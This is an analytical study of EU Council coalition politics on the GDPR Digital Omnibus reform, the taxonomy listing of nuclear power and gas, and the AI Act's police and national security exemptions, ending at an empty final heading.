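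In late 2023 the Council still called the GDPR a success, as the Danish presidency recalled in the Council of the EU's *Way forward for a simplified application of the GDPR* (2025). The campaign group noyb published a Council document with the positions of nine governments. All but Germany opposed a complete reopening of the law, according to Agence Europe's *Germany is only member country determined to see European Commission reopen GDPR*. Germany acted early, unlike on copyright, and had already sent the Commission its own proposals for simplifying the GDPR. The Commission took up these proposals in its package, according to Frankfurt School's *Positions on individual provisions* (2026).

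The Commission proposed four changes that mattered most in the Council:

- Data would no longer count as personal for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if somebody else could.
- A new article would confirm that companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI with personal data.
- Users could set their cookie preferences once, for example in the browser, and websites would have to respect the choice.
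- Companies would report security incidents through a single EU entry point.

In February 2026, governments deleted the new definition of personal data in their first Council compromise, which Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described as the end of the reform. The data protection authorities had also objected to the definition. They argued that it should state what personal data is, not what it isn't, and that the Commission should not decide by implementing act when data stops being personal, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In April, the second compromise also deleted the AI article, which the authorities had accepted on condition that it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

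### How the cookie choice disappeared

The browser-level cookie choice lasted until June. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), the Cypriot presidency asked the ambassadors whether to keep it. It noted that this was the only part of the proposal meant to simplify things for users in a concrete way. It also acknowledged that many governments had complained about the lack of an impact assessment, a study of a law's likely effects that the Commission normally publishes with its proposal.

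Germany and France opposed the mechanism because they feared it would damage the European economy, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Denmark and Czechia welcomed its deletion, and Germany backed a Polish non-paper on the subject, according to *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), the Council of the EU's collection of written comments from fourteen governments. Germany wrote that a large majority of the ambassadors had asked for an impact assessment. It listed fourteen questions that the assessment should answer, many of them about the income of publishers and other media that depend on advertising.

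Demanding a study was an effective way to defeat the clause because governments could argue, correctly, that the Commission had not done enough analysis, without having to defend unpopular cookie banners. The same argument applied to the AI article, but Germany and Czechia insisted that the Council restore that clause without waiting for a study.

### How the AI clause came back

The written comments also show that Germany submitted joint drafts, one with Sweden on pseudonymised data and one with Poland on requests from individuals. Denmark supported both. Pseudonymised data are records in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key separately. Under the German-Swedish draft, these records would not count as personal data for a company that could not identify the people in them. They would count as personal data again if the company passed them to someone who could, and firms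 that process data on another's behalf could not use the rule. The draft built on a 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice.

Germany said it could not accept the presidency's text and warned that Chancellor Friedrich Merz might complain at that week's summit about its lack of ambition. Czechia called the return of the AI article essential before the Council closed its position. On 22 June the presidency nevertheless sent the ambassadors a draft mandate that still lacked the AI article (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The draft changed fourteen articles of the GDPR, which most governments had not wanted to reopen, and added a paragraph on passing on pseudonymised data. The presidency withdrew the text before the ambassadors' meeting on 26 June because it lacked support (Tar, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest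 draft lacks member-state support*, 2026), and Ireland inherited the file.

Ireland's compromise of 3 September restored the AI article and took up the idea that coded data are not personal for those who cannot identify anyone from them. It also added a limited exemption from cookie consent for measuring ads based only on the page a user is viewing (Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). Czechia had asked for such an exemption in June, and Denmark had regretted its absence.

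Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia still opposed the AI article, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. The other three argued that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies, because a law with special rules for AI will need new ones for the next technology. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark, by contrast, kept pressing for more changes. About a week before the ambassadors' meeting of 7 October, Germany stopped a planned vote and asked for a new category of "low-risk processors" outside the GDPR, which even some of its allies did not support.

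### What the mandate says

The governments adopted their mandate on 21 October 2026. It leaves the definition of personal data unchanged, as headlines reported, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that a new Article 25a brings back part of what the Commission wanted. The article's core is very close to the German-Swedish draft, and it too excludes firms that work on another's behalf.

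Under a new Article 88bis, companies may develop and operate AI systems with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Many already do, although lawyers dispute whether the current law allows it. Sensitive data, such as health records, is allowed in training material only if it got there by accident. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers.

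noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the article a "digital expropriation" and maintains that companies' interests would automatically prevail. That reading probably goes too far. The article refers to the existing legal basis, and with it comes the duty to weigh a company's interest against those of the people concerned. noyb is on firmer ground when it dismisses the added safeguards, a reference to the right to object and to the general duty to take protective measures, because both would apply anyway. A regulator or court that now has doubts about a company's balancing test would have to reckon with a law that names AI as a permitted purpose.

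The mandate would also make companies report a data breach to the regulator only if it is likely to cause a high risk, a threshold the Council asked for in June 2015 but lost in trilogue. The deadline would rise from 72 to 96 hours. The Council replaced the single EU entry point for incident reports with one in each country.

Here is what became of Germany's main demands:

| Germany's demand | Mandate of October 2026 |
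|---|---|
| Drop the browser-level cookie choice | Dropped |
| A legal basis for AI in the GDPR | Included |
| Pseudonymised data not personal for those who cannot identify anyone | Included |
| Websites may ask again three months after a user answers a cookie banner | Four months; the Commission had proposed six |
| An impact assessment of the cookie rules | None before the vote |
| Exempt "low-risk processors" from the GDPR | Not included; the Commission is to report on whether the duties are proportionate for smaller firms |
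| Stronger protection of trade secrets when companies must share data | Still too weak, in Germany's view |

### Why Germany, Austria and Estonia lost

Germany voted against the mandate all the same, together with Austria and Estonia. Using the population shares for 2026, the three add up to:

18.47% (Germany) + 2.0% (Austria) + 0.3% (Estonia) = 20.8%

The three states were one short of the four that a blocking minority needs, and more than 14 points short of the population threshold. Adding France, with its 15.18%, would have given them four members and almost 36%, enough to block. According to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, France had also wanted stronger protection of trade secrets, as had Italy, Spain, Portugal and Austria. But the cookie choice that France opposed was already gone. Without France, even adding Spain, Bulgaria and Latvia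 would have brought the group to only about 33.5%, and it would still have lost.

Such a group would have had little to agree on anyway. Germany had demanded the AI article, and Estonia opposed it. Germany and Austria both wanted extra protection for trade secrets, but Czechia, the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece preferred an earlier draft without it. Any concession that might have satisfied Germany would have lost votes from other governments.

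This looks a good deal like Novak's account of the Council, in which the presidency makes concessions until it has a majority and then stops. In June the presidency had no majority, so Germany's demands mattered. By October Ireland had satisfied enough of the other states to do without Germany's vote. Novak's unwritten rule that the presidency does not let a large state be outvoted did not hold here, though the three-week delay shows that Ireland tried to follow it. Germany may also have been content to lose, since it could tell companies at home that it had fought for more while keeping most of what it had won. No published document establishes its motive.

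Campaigners explain the result differently. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, describes a massive lobbying campaign by technology companies with German and Irish support. The German part fits the written record well, but Ireland's role is harder to judge. Ireland hosts many of the companies that would benefit, and its draft restored the AI article. However, its presidency had inherited a file that had just failed without that article, so a presidency with no companies to protect might have done the same.

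### Since the vote

No trilogue had begun by early December 2026, because the Parliament has no position yet. It expects to agree one in February 2027, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that heads of government set in March for agreement on all pending omnibus packages. The two members leading the work disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, wants real deregulation. They must also work through more than 1,500 amendments.

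In November, a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*). Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. The mandate would make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider unfounded or excessive.

The governments that lost in October will get another chance when the Council votes on a deal with the Parliament. The Parliament could easily reopen the AI article, which would give Germany and Czechia a reason to resist the final text and Spain and Estonia a reason to support it. Because three governments are opposed, the Council is not unanimous and also needs the Commission's consent to its changes.

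## How did nuclear power and gas get into the EU taxonomy?

The EU taxonomy is a list of economic activities that companies and investment funds may describe as environmentally sustainable. Although it is not a technology law, it shows what coalitions do when a law leaves its hardest question to a later Commission act, as parts of the AI Act do. In 2019 governments and the Parliament disagreed over whether to list nuclear power and natural gas. They agreed on the law without deciding, and in 2022 the Commission added both through a delegated act.

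### What the list does

In June 2020, the European Union adopted Regulation 2020/852, which sets up the taxonomy. To qualify, an activity must contribute substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change or protecting biodiversity, without significantly harming any of them. It must also respect minimum social safeguards and meet technical criteria set by the Commission, for example a limit on emissions per kilowatt-hour.

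The regulation requires firms that sell a fund as green to disclose how much of its money goes into listed activities, and large companies to report how much of their turnover and spending is tied to them. It does not ban or subsidise anything. Governments fought over the list because they expected it to steer private money, and a new reactor or gas plant needs a lot of it.

Nuclear power and gas eventually entered the taxonomy as transitional activities, a category for activities with no feasible low-carbon alternative. Activities in this category must match the best emissions performance in their industry. They must not hold back cleaner technologies or commit the economy to carbon-heavy plants for decades.

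### The dispute of December 2019

The Commission proposed the taxonomy regulation in May 2018. According to an AFP report on the news site SpaceWar, France and eastern European governments wanted it to include nuclear power, while Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Greece opposed this, partly because their voters feared another Chernobyl or Fukushima.

On 5 December 2019 the Finnish presidency and the Parliament's negotiators reached a deal on the taxonomy whose "do no harm" test seemed likely to exclude nuclear power. Six days later the deal failed to pass Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. Euractiv (2019) names nine governments that rejected it: Britain, France, Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Bulgaria and Slovenia. Together they represented more than 40% of the EU's population at the time, enough to block the law if all nine withheld their support.

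The German Green MEP Sven Giegold complained in *Classification of sustainable investments* that there was technically no blocking minority, because France had asked to renegotiate the text instead of rejecting it. Finland still softened the wording of the harm test in response. This won over France and the UK, among others, according to an official involved in the talks cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Green finance deal reached by EU states on nuclear compromise*.

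The final text excluded only solid fossil fuels such as coal by name, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach agreement on taxonomy on sustainable finance*. Nuclear power and gas could qualify if they passed the harm test, and the Commission would write the criteria for that test later. Agence Europe's *Member States confirm agreement on taxonomy on sustainable finance* reported that 25 of the then 28 governments approved the deal on 18 December, while Austria, Hungary and Poland abstained.

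The opponents of nuclear power believed they had lost nothing. Bas Eickhout, the Green MEP who led the talks for the Parliament, called the changes "cosmetic". Giegold expected the harm test to be so strict that nuclear power would fail it in practice. Both were relying on the Commission to write strict criteria. Germany, Luxembourg and Greece voted for the law with the same expectation. Their votes moved the decision to a stage where opponents have much less power.

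### Why an objection needs twenty governments

In the Council, a blocking minority can stop an ordinary law by withholding its support, but opponents of a delegated act need a large majority to stop it. Under the taxonomy regulation, the Parliament and the Council each have four months to object, and either can extend the period by two months.

In the Council, an objection needs the votes of 20 states with 65% of the EU's population, as S&P Global (2022) explained during the dispute. The number is higher than the usual fifteen because the EU treaties require 72% of the states, instead of 55%, when the Council acts without a Commission proposal:

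0.72 × 27 = 19.44, rounded up to 20

Eight governments, however small, can therefore save a delegated act by abstaining, whereas abstaining on an ordinary law helps to block it. In the Parliament, an objection needs a majority of all members, so members who abstain or stay away also help the Commission.

Germany, Spain, Austria, Portugal, Denmark and Luxembourg all publicly opposed nuclear power in 2021. On current figures, these six countries have about 35% of the EU's population, which is right at the threshold for blocking an ordinary law. To block a delegated act, they needed fourteen more governments.

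The Council and the Parliament can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, but that doesn't undo the acts already in force. Governments that want to influence the criteria do better to lobby the Commission before it adopts them. The regulation gives them a formal way to do this through an expert group of national officials that advises the Commission on the criteria.

### Ten governments delay the first act

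The Commission's draft criteria, published on 20 November 2020, set a limit for power plants of 100 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, less than a third of what an ordinary gas plant emits. Simon (2021) reports in *EU green finance advisors asked to clarify ‘transition’ to net-zero climate goal* that ten states led by Poland circulated a joint paper asking to keep gas as a transition fuel and threatened to veto the act.

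Ten states could not have vetoed the green finance rules, because an objection needed twenty, although the headline of Euractiv's *Brussels postponed green finance rules after 10 EU states wielded veto* (2021) said they had. The Commission still gave way. On 20 January 2021 it asked its advisory group, the Platform on Sustainable Finance, to reconsider how the taxonomy could help companies in transition.

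The threat was probably not the only reason for the delay, since officials also had to process more than 46,000 replies to the public consultation. But the Commission needs the same ten governments to pass its other laws, and it had little to gain from starting a new system by overriding more than a third of the member states. Sandrine Dixson-Declève, a member of the advisory group, blamed lobbying by big business and insisted that gas did not meet the regulation's standard of a substantial contribution.

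The Commission then adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* on 4 June 2021, with criteria for renewable energy and many other activities but none for the disputed technologies, nuclear power and fossil gas. It had announced in April that a second act would deal with both.

### Two camps write letters

The Commission's April decision followed a 19 March letter from seven heads of state or government. In *The role of nuclear power in the EU climate and energy policy*, Babiš, Cîțu, Macron and colleagues (2021) asked for equal treatment of all low-emission technologies "within all policies, including taxonomy". They relied heavily on legal arguments, writing that the Euratom Treaty obliges the EU to promote nuclear power and that the EU treaties leave each state free to choose its energy sources. France was the only western European signatory.

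Over the next ten months, groups of governments published or sent the following demands:

| Date | Governments | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Czechia, France, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | Treat nuclear power like other low-emission technologies |
| Mid-2021 | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain | Keep nuclear power out |
| October 2021 | The seven of March, plus Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland | Include nuclear power before the end of the year |
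| November 2021 | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, Portugal | Keep nuclear power out |
| January 2022 | Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden | Keep gas out |

The two camps argued mainly about a report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service. After the regulation's first expert group left nuclear power off its list, the Commission asked the centre to reassess it. The centre concluded in spring 2021 that nuclear power does no more harm to health or the environment than other power technologies already on the list. According to Linklaters' *Inclusion of nuclear and natural gas in EU taxonomy*, a second committee of scientific advisers broadly agreed, provided that regulation is strong enough.

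Five environment and energy ministers wrote to the Commission that the centre's conclusion was "a misconception" based on serious errors of method, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy faces hurdles to be included in clean energy investments*. Finance ministers were also divided in July. Luxembourg's minister warned that including nuclear power would damage the taxonomy's credibility, while seven governments led by France wanted the second act "as soon as possible", according to Agence Europe's *Divisions in Ecofin Council over inclusion of nuclear in EU taxonomy resurface*.

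By October the pro-nuclear camp had grown to ten states, which the Czech energy ministry called a "Nuclear Alliance". Fifteen of their ministers signed an article that appeared in several European newspapers. The Czech industry minister, Karel Havlíček, pointed out in World Nuclear News' *Ten EU nations call for nuclear's inclusion in taxonomy* that France would take over the Council presidency in January. The presidency has no special role in adopting a delegated act, but the size of the camp mattered because an objection needs twenty governments, and with ten in favour at most seventeen could object.

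Opponents of nuclear power responded at the Glasgow climate conference on 11 November. In the *Joint Declaration for a nuclear-free EU Taxonomy* (2021), ministers from five governments accepted that each state may choose nuclear power for itself, but warned that many savers would lose faith in "sustainable" products that included it. Their legal argument, Kurmayer reported, was that nuclear power fails the regulation's harm test. Portugal had replaced Spain, which had signed the summer letter, so the group still had five members, far short of twenty.

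### Germany wanted gas

Germany led the campaign against nuclear power, but its government saw new gas plants as essential because it was closing its last reactors and wanted to stop burning coal, ideally by 2030. The Commission's draft of the second act, which governments received on 31 December 2021, admitted gas plants if they burned growing shares of hydrogen or other low-carbon gases from 2026. S&P Global reported that Germany's reply rejected the nuclear part and called the intermediate steps for gas unrealistic because there would not be enough hydrogen.

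Austria, Denmark, Luxembourg and Spain rejected both the nuclear and gas parts of the draft, while the Netherlands and Sweden objected only to gas. Opponents of one technology thus often supported the other. The Council and the Parliament could only accept or reject the two together because the Commission had put them in a single act.

The Commission's advisers opposed including nuclear power and gas. Thirteen members of the first expert group had already warned about gas in an open letter in December, according to Agence Europe's *Around 15 former members of Expert Group on Sustainable Finance warn*. In January 2022 the Platform on Sustainable Finance found that the nuclear criteria would not reliably prevent significant harm to the environment. It also wanted to keep the limit for gas at 100 grams, far below the 270 grams in the Commission's draft (Malay Mail, 2022). The regulation obliges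 the Commission to consult the Platform but not to follow its advice.

The Commission approved the act in principle on 2 February 2022 and formally adopted it on 9 March. New reactors qualify if they receive their construction permit by 2045, and gas plants if they receive theirs by 2030 and replace a dirtier plant. Gas plants must also emit less than 270 grams per kilowatt-hour or use an alternative that the European Union's text justifies as giving similar results over 20 years. Under this alternative, a plant may emit on average 550 kilograms a year for each kilowatt of its capacity. For a modern plant that emits about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, this allows:

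550 kg ÷ 0.35 kg = about 1,570 hours a year

The rule suits a plant that runs roughly 18% of the time, as a backup when there is little wind or sun. The final act dropped the intermediate steps that Germany had called unrealistic and kept only the last step, a full switch to low-carbon gases by the end of 2035.

### The objection fails

The Council did not object. Opponents had a better chance in the Parliament, whose economic and environment committees voted to object in June. In the plenary on 6 July 2022, 278 members voted for the objection and 328 against, with 33 abstentions. The objection needed 353 votes, a majority of the 705 members, but it would also have failed under a simple majority, so the reversed rule didn't decide the outcome in the Parliament.

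It had more effect in the Council, where the opponents never had a realistic chance of blocking the act and so had little reason to build a wider coalition. The act has applied since January 2023.

### Austria goes to court

Austria sued the Commission in October 2022. Its then environment minister, Leonore Gewessler, said that nuclear power and gas were "neither green nor sustainable" (AFP, *Austria challenges EU 'green' nuclear label in court*, 2022). The country has rejected nuclear power since 1978, when a narrow majority voted in a referendum against starting up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. An Austrian government loses little support at home by bringing such a case, even if the court rejects it.

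The main legal question was whether the Commission was allowed to decide the matter. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may only fill in the non-essential parts of a law, and the essential choices belong to the Parliament and the Council. Austria argued that the status of nuclear power and gas was an essential choice.

The EU's General Court dismissed Austria's challenge, T-625/22, on 10 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025) summarises the reasons. The judges found that the legislators had properly given the Commission this power and that the Commission had not exceeded it. The Commission was entitled to conclude that nuclear power causes almost no greenhouse gas emissions, and that renewables could not yet meet demand continuously on a sufficient scale. It had adequately considered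 accidents and radioactive waste, and it did not have to require more protection than existing nuclear law provides.

The judges dismissed Austria's arguments about droughts and other climate hazards as too speculative. They also held that the Commission could ignore uranium mining and the risk of war or sabotage, since it had not examined such matters for other energy sources either. On gas, they accepted an approach that cuts emissions in stages while keeping supply secure.

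Nine governments, all members of the Nuclear Alliance, supported the Commission in court, and only Luxembourg supported Austria. Germany, Denmark and Portugal had signed the Glasgow declaration with Austria and Luxembourg but stayed out of the case. It is politically easier for a government to sign a declaration than to join a public lawsuit against the Commission and nine other governments.

EREF (2025), a federation of renewable energy companies, called the judgment "a blank cheque for gas and nuclear" and warned that the Commission could now settle politically sensitive questions by delegated act. EREF has a commercial interest in keeping its competitors off the list, but its concern is reasonable. The governments knew in 2019 that they were leaving open whether to include gas and nuclear, and the judges did not treat the political weight of that question as a reason to send it back to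 them.

In November 2025 Austria decided to appeal to the Court of Justice. Its environment ministry argued in Vienna.at's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable* that the General Court had applied the wrong standard of review, that the Commission had broken important procedural rules, and that the act had settled fundamental questions that the treaties reserve for legislation. An appeal can concern only points of law, so the judges would not decide again whether nuclear power is safe. Brussels Signal's *Austria appeals to EU’s top court to drop ‘sustainable’ label for nuclear* (2025) describes the appeal as Austria's last chance to overturn the decision.

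### Was it a Franco-German trade?

Many observers see the 2022 act as a bargain in which France got nuclear power and Germany got gas. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, writes that the Commission acted under pressure from both governments. Some evidence supports this view. The Commission put both technologies in one act, and it dropped the steps on hydrogen that Germany had objected to. Germany complained loudly about the nuclear half but did not go to court over it.

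No published document records such a deal, but the sequence of events suggests that a larger group secured the inclusion of both technologies. Poland and nine other governments had forced a delay over gas by January 2021, and in March France and six central and eastern European governments asked for nuclear power to be included. The Commission announced the combined act in April, nine months before Germany commented on the draft. Enerdata's *EU Court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria’s challenge* (2025) names France, Poland and Romania as the source of the pressure, but not Germany. Poland and Czechia wanted both technologies to replace coal, so they had no need to trade one for the other. Germany probably influenced the terms for gas more than the decision to admit it.

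The Commission says that both technologies help countries give up coal while renewables grow, and that strict conditions prevent abuse. This explanation is more convincing for nuclear power, because the Joint Research Centre had supplied new evidence between the first act and the second. For gas, the main change since the strict draft of November 2020 was that more governments were complaining. The General Court's judgment doesn't settle why the Commission included the two technologies, because the judges only considered whether it was entitled to its conclusions.

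## How did governments win the AI Act's police and national security exemptions?

The Commission's AI Act proposal of 21 April 2021 regulated uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself. It banned a few practices, such as public authorities scoring citizens by their behaviour. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, stayed legal, but developers had to test and document these systems, make human oversight possible and register them in an EU database. Companies offering chatbots only had to tell people that they were talking to a machine, and most other uses carried no new duties.

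Three of the eight areas on the high-risk list concerned interior ministries: biometrics, law enforcement, and migration and border control. These areas covered lie detectors and software that estimates whether someone will commit another crime.

The Commission also wanted to ban police from using live facial recognition ("real-time remote biometric identification" in the Act) in public places. Cameras film passers-by, and software immediately compares their faces with a database, for instance of wanted people. Police could still use it to look for victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to search for suspects of 32 types of offence. A court or an independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases. The proposal excluded systems built or used exclusively for military purposes, but not those used for national security.

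### How the Council rewrote the text

In October 2020, before the AI Act was proposed, fourteen governments warned in a joint paper that the EU might classify too much AI as high-risk. They were the twelve D9+ members of the time, plus France and Latvia. France was therefore already close to the open-markets camp on this law, although the two had opposed each other on data flows and copyright.

Interior ministries had an opportunity to seek exemptions within six weeks. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a note for ambassadors and ministers, the Portuguese presidency asked whether the ban on police use of live facial recognition was proportionate, since others could still use the technology under the GDPR's exceptions. It suggested a separate impact assessment for the security sector and noted that criminals "do not follow any type of restrictions". Critics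 later used the same gap to argue for a wider ban. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council’s general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* includes the objection that companies, and all public authorities except the police, could still use the technology.

The Council's working party on telecommunications handled the AI Act. Slovenia redrafted the articles on scope, bans and high-risk uses in the second half of 2021. France redrafted the rest and presented the first complete redraft in June 2022, and Czechia produced several more versions that autumn. Member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed on the last version on 18 November, according to the Council of the EU, and ministers adopted it unchanged as their general approach on 6 December 2022.

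The governments made three main changes in favour of their security services, one of which excluded all military, defence and national security activities from the law, whether a public body or a private company carried them out.

Second, they widened the exceptions for live facial recognition. A threat no longer had to be imminent, and a threat to health or critical infrastructure was enough. Police could search for suspects of any offence with a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law, as well as the 32 types on the Commission's list. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, stated that prisons and border control areas were not public places, so the ban did not apply there.

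Third, governments reduced the duties of police and border authorities. *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, traced one change to the Czech presidency's third draft, which exempted "sensitive operational data" from six provisions. Police would have to warn a system's developer about a risk, for example, but could leave out such data. Statewatch asked whether the exemption covered only the data or also the algorithms that process them. Under the general approach, police and border authorities also didn't have to register their systems in the public database. In an emergency, police could use a high-risk system that had not yet passed its safety checks.

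The Council also removed three uses from the high-risk list: police detection of deepfakes, searches of large data sets for crime patterns, and checks on whether travel documents are genuine. The governments did tighten some rules, mainly for others. They extended the ban on social scoring to companies and added life and health insurance to the high-risk list.

### Who pushed, and who objected

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), published by the journalism team Investigate Europe, uses more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings to show which governments wanted these changes. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria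 backed France at a later meeting. Together the nine countries had about 43% of the EU's population, enough to block the law.

Other governments cared more about particular police tools:

| Demand in autumn 2023 | Governments that the journalists name |
|---|---|
| A longer list of offences for live facial recognition | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Greece |
| Explicit exclusion of prisons and border areas from the ban | Greece |
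| No wide ban on emotion recognition, meaning software that infers feelings from faces or voices | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia |
| No complete ban on software that predicts crime | Spain, Ireland, Czechia, Finland |

France also wanted police to be able to search for a person who displays a religious or political belief, for instance by wearing a badge, if that person is involved in violent extremism or poses a terrorist risk.

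Germany was the most prominent objector. Its three governing parties had agreed to keep biometric recognition out of public spaces, according to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023). Germany's position paper also proposed a ban on software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. But the government's submissions to the Council were narrower than the parties' pledge. They opposed live identification in public but accepted the analysis of recorded footage, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act biometrics use*.

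Germany supported the general approach anyway, but asked in a Council annex to the text that "some need for improvements" be considered in the talks with the Parliament. Opponents of nuclear power had taken a similar risk on the taxonomy in 2019. The presidency's negotiating mandate did not include the changes Germany wanted.

Germany had little chance of blocking the text. Nineteen governments appear in Investigate Europe's account as supporters of at least one security demand. Even if Germany had won over all seven others, the group would still have fallen short, using the population shares for 2023:

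18.6% (Germany) + 14.6% (Poland, Belgium, Austria, Croatia, Slovenia, Luxembourg, Malta) = 33.2%

That is below the 35% threshold, and eight states are too few to block by number. The calculation is rough, because the nineteen did not all want the same things and some governments may have spoken at meetings the journalists did not report.

### From four texts to one law

In June 2023 the Parliament took the opposite course, removing every exception to the ban on live facial recognition and extending the ban to all users. It also wanted a judge to authorise the analysis of recorded footage, and it banned several other practices, including emotion recognition by police and border guards.

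Spain, which held the presidency in the second half of 2023, sought a package deal. In an October note, the Council of the EU proposed fewer new bans than the Parliament wanted, and the uses it declined to ban would move to the high-risk list. In return, governments would accept narrower exceptions for live facial recognition. Spain suggested cutting the list of offences from 32 to 16.

National security was harder to settle. In November the presidency of the Council of the EU reported that the Parliament seemed to have "no flexibility" on the Council's wording. It therefore split the clause into one part that would leave the states' powers over national security untouched and another that would exclude military and defence systems outright. On 29 November, the day the ambassadors discussed this plan, sixteen civil society groups appealed to governments in EDRi's *Council risks failing human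 rights in the AI Act* (2023) to regulate police, migration and security authorities effectively.

In the last trilogue, which began on 6 December, the Council side presented a text listing nineteen offences for which police could use live facial recognition. Henning published it in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. The negotiators settled on sixteen offences, dropping computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

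This is how the four versions compare:

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and national security | Excludes systems that are exclusively military | Excludes military, defence and national security activities | As the Commission | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
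| Live facial recognition: victims | Potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Potential victims of any crime | No exception | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing people |
| Live facial recognition: threats | Imminent threat to life or physical safety; terrorist attack | No need for the threat to be imminent; also health and critical infrastructure | No exception | Imminent threat to life or physical safety; genuine threat of a terrorist attack |
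| Live facial recognition: suspects | 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years | The same, plus national offences with at least five years | No exception | 16 types of offence with at least four years |

The governments kept the principle that police may use live facial recognition, but the exceptions in the law are narrower than those the Commission proposed. Police also need an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and they can use it only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it. The governments got almost everything they wanted on national security, including a clause that the Commission had never proposed.

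Governments may have gained ground after the December agreement, while officials worked out the wording over the following weeks. eucrim's *Parliament and Council Reach Provisional Agreement on World's First AI Rules* lists only military and defence systems as excluded outright, and states that the Act should not affect national powers over national security. The final Article 2(3), which Verfassungsblog quotes, adds national security to the outright exclusion. The gain is limited because the exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for these purposes, so a system sold to both an intelligence service and the police remains under the Act.

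Police and border authorities also kept most of their lighter obligations under the Act. They register high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public can't see, and they can use an unchecked system in an emergency. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. Large EU databases for migration and policing have until the end of 2030 to comply.

### Do the treaties require the exclusion?

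The governments based their case on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military uses, they also argued that public international law was better suited to regulating lethal force. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) agrees that autonomous weapons need international rules more than regional ones.

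Whether the Act applies to a system depends on its purpose, not who owns it. The Act covers police use of a military surveillance system for ordinary policing, but not an intelligence service's use of a commercial product for national security.

Critics reply that the EU's Court of Justice reads security exceptions strictly. The court ruled in 2020 and 2022 on telecoms companies that kept customers' data for national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that under these rulings private companies remain subject to EU law and a state must justify its use of the exception. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a company that works for an intelligence service, and the state doesn't have to justify using the exclusion under the Act.

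The exclusion is wider than the treaties require, as critics say, but that doesn't make it illegal, because the treaties limit what the EU may regulate without obliging it to regulate everything up to that limit. The width still matters to the people being monitored, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds national authorities only when they implement EU law. Someone whom a security service monitors with an excluded system therefore has to rely mostly on national courts and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expects the exemptions to have little effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, answers that oversight mostly starts only after the violation.

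In 2025 Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and allowed facial recognition against protesters, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. Campaigners asked the Commission to take Hungary to court for breaking the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition. Hungary had not invoked national security then, but a government that did could argue that the ban no longer applied.

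The clause also affected negotiations on an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. According to Biometric Update's *EU parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*, one option the Czech presidency gave governments was to exclude national security from that treaty too, because the AI Act excluded it.

### Why broad agreement won more than a late threat

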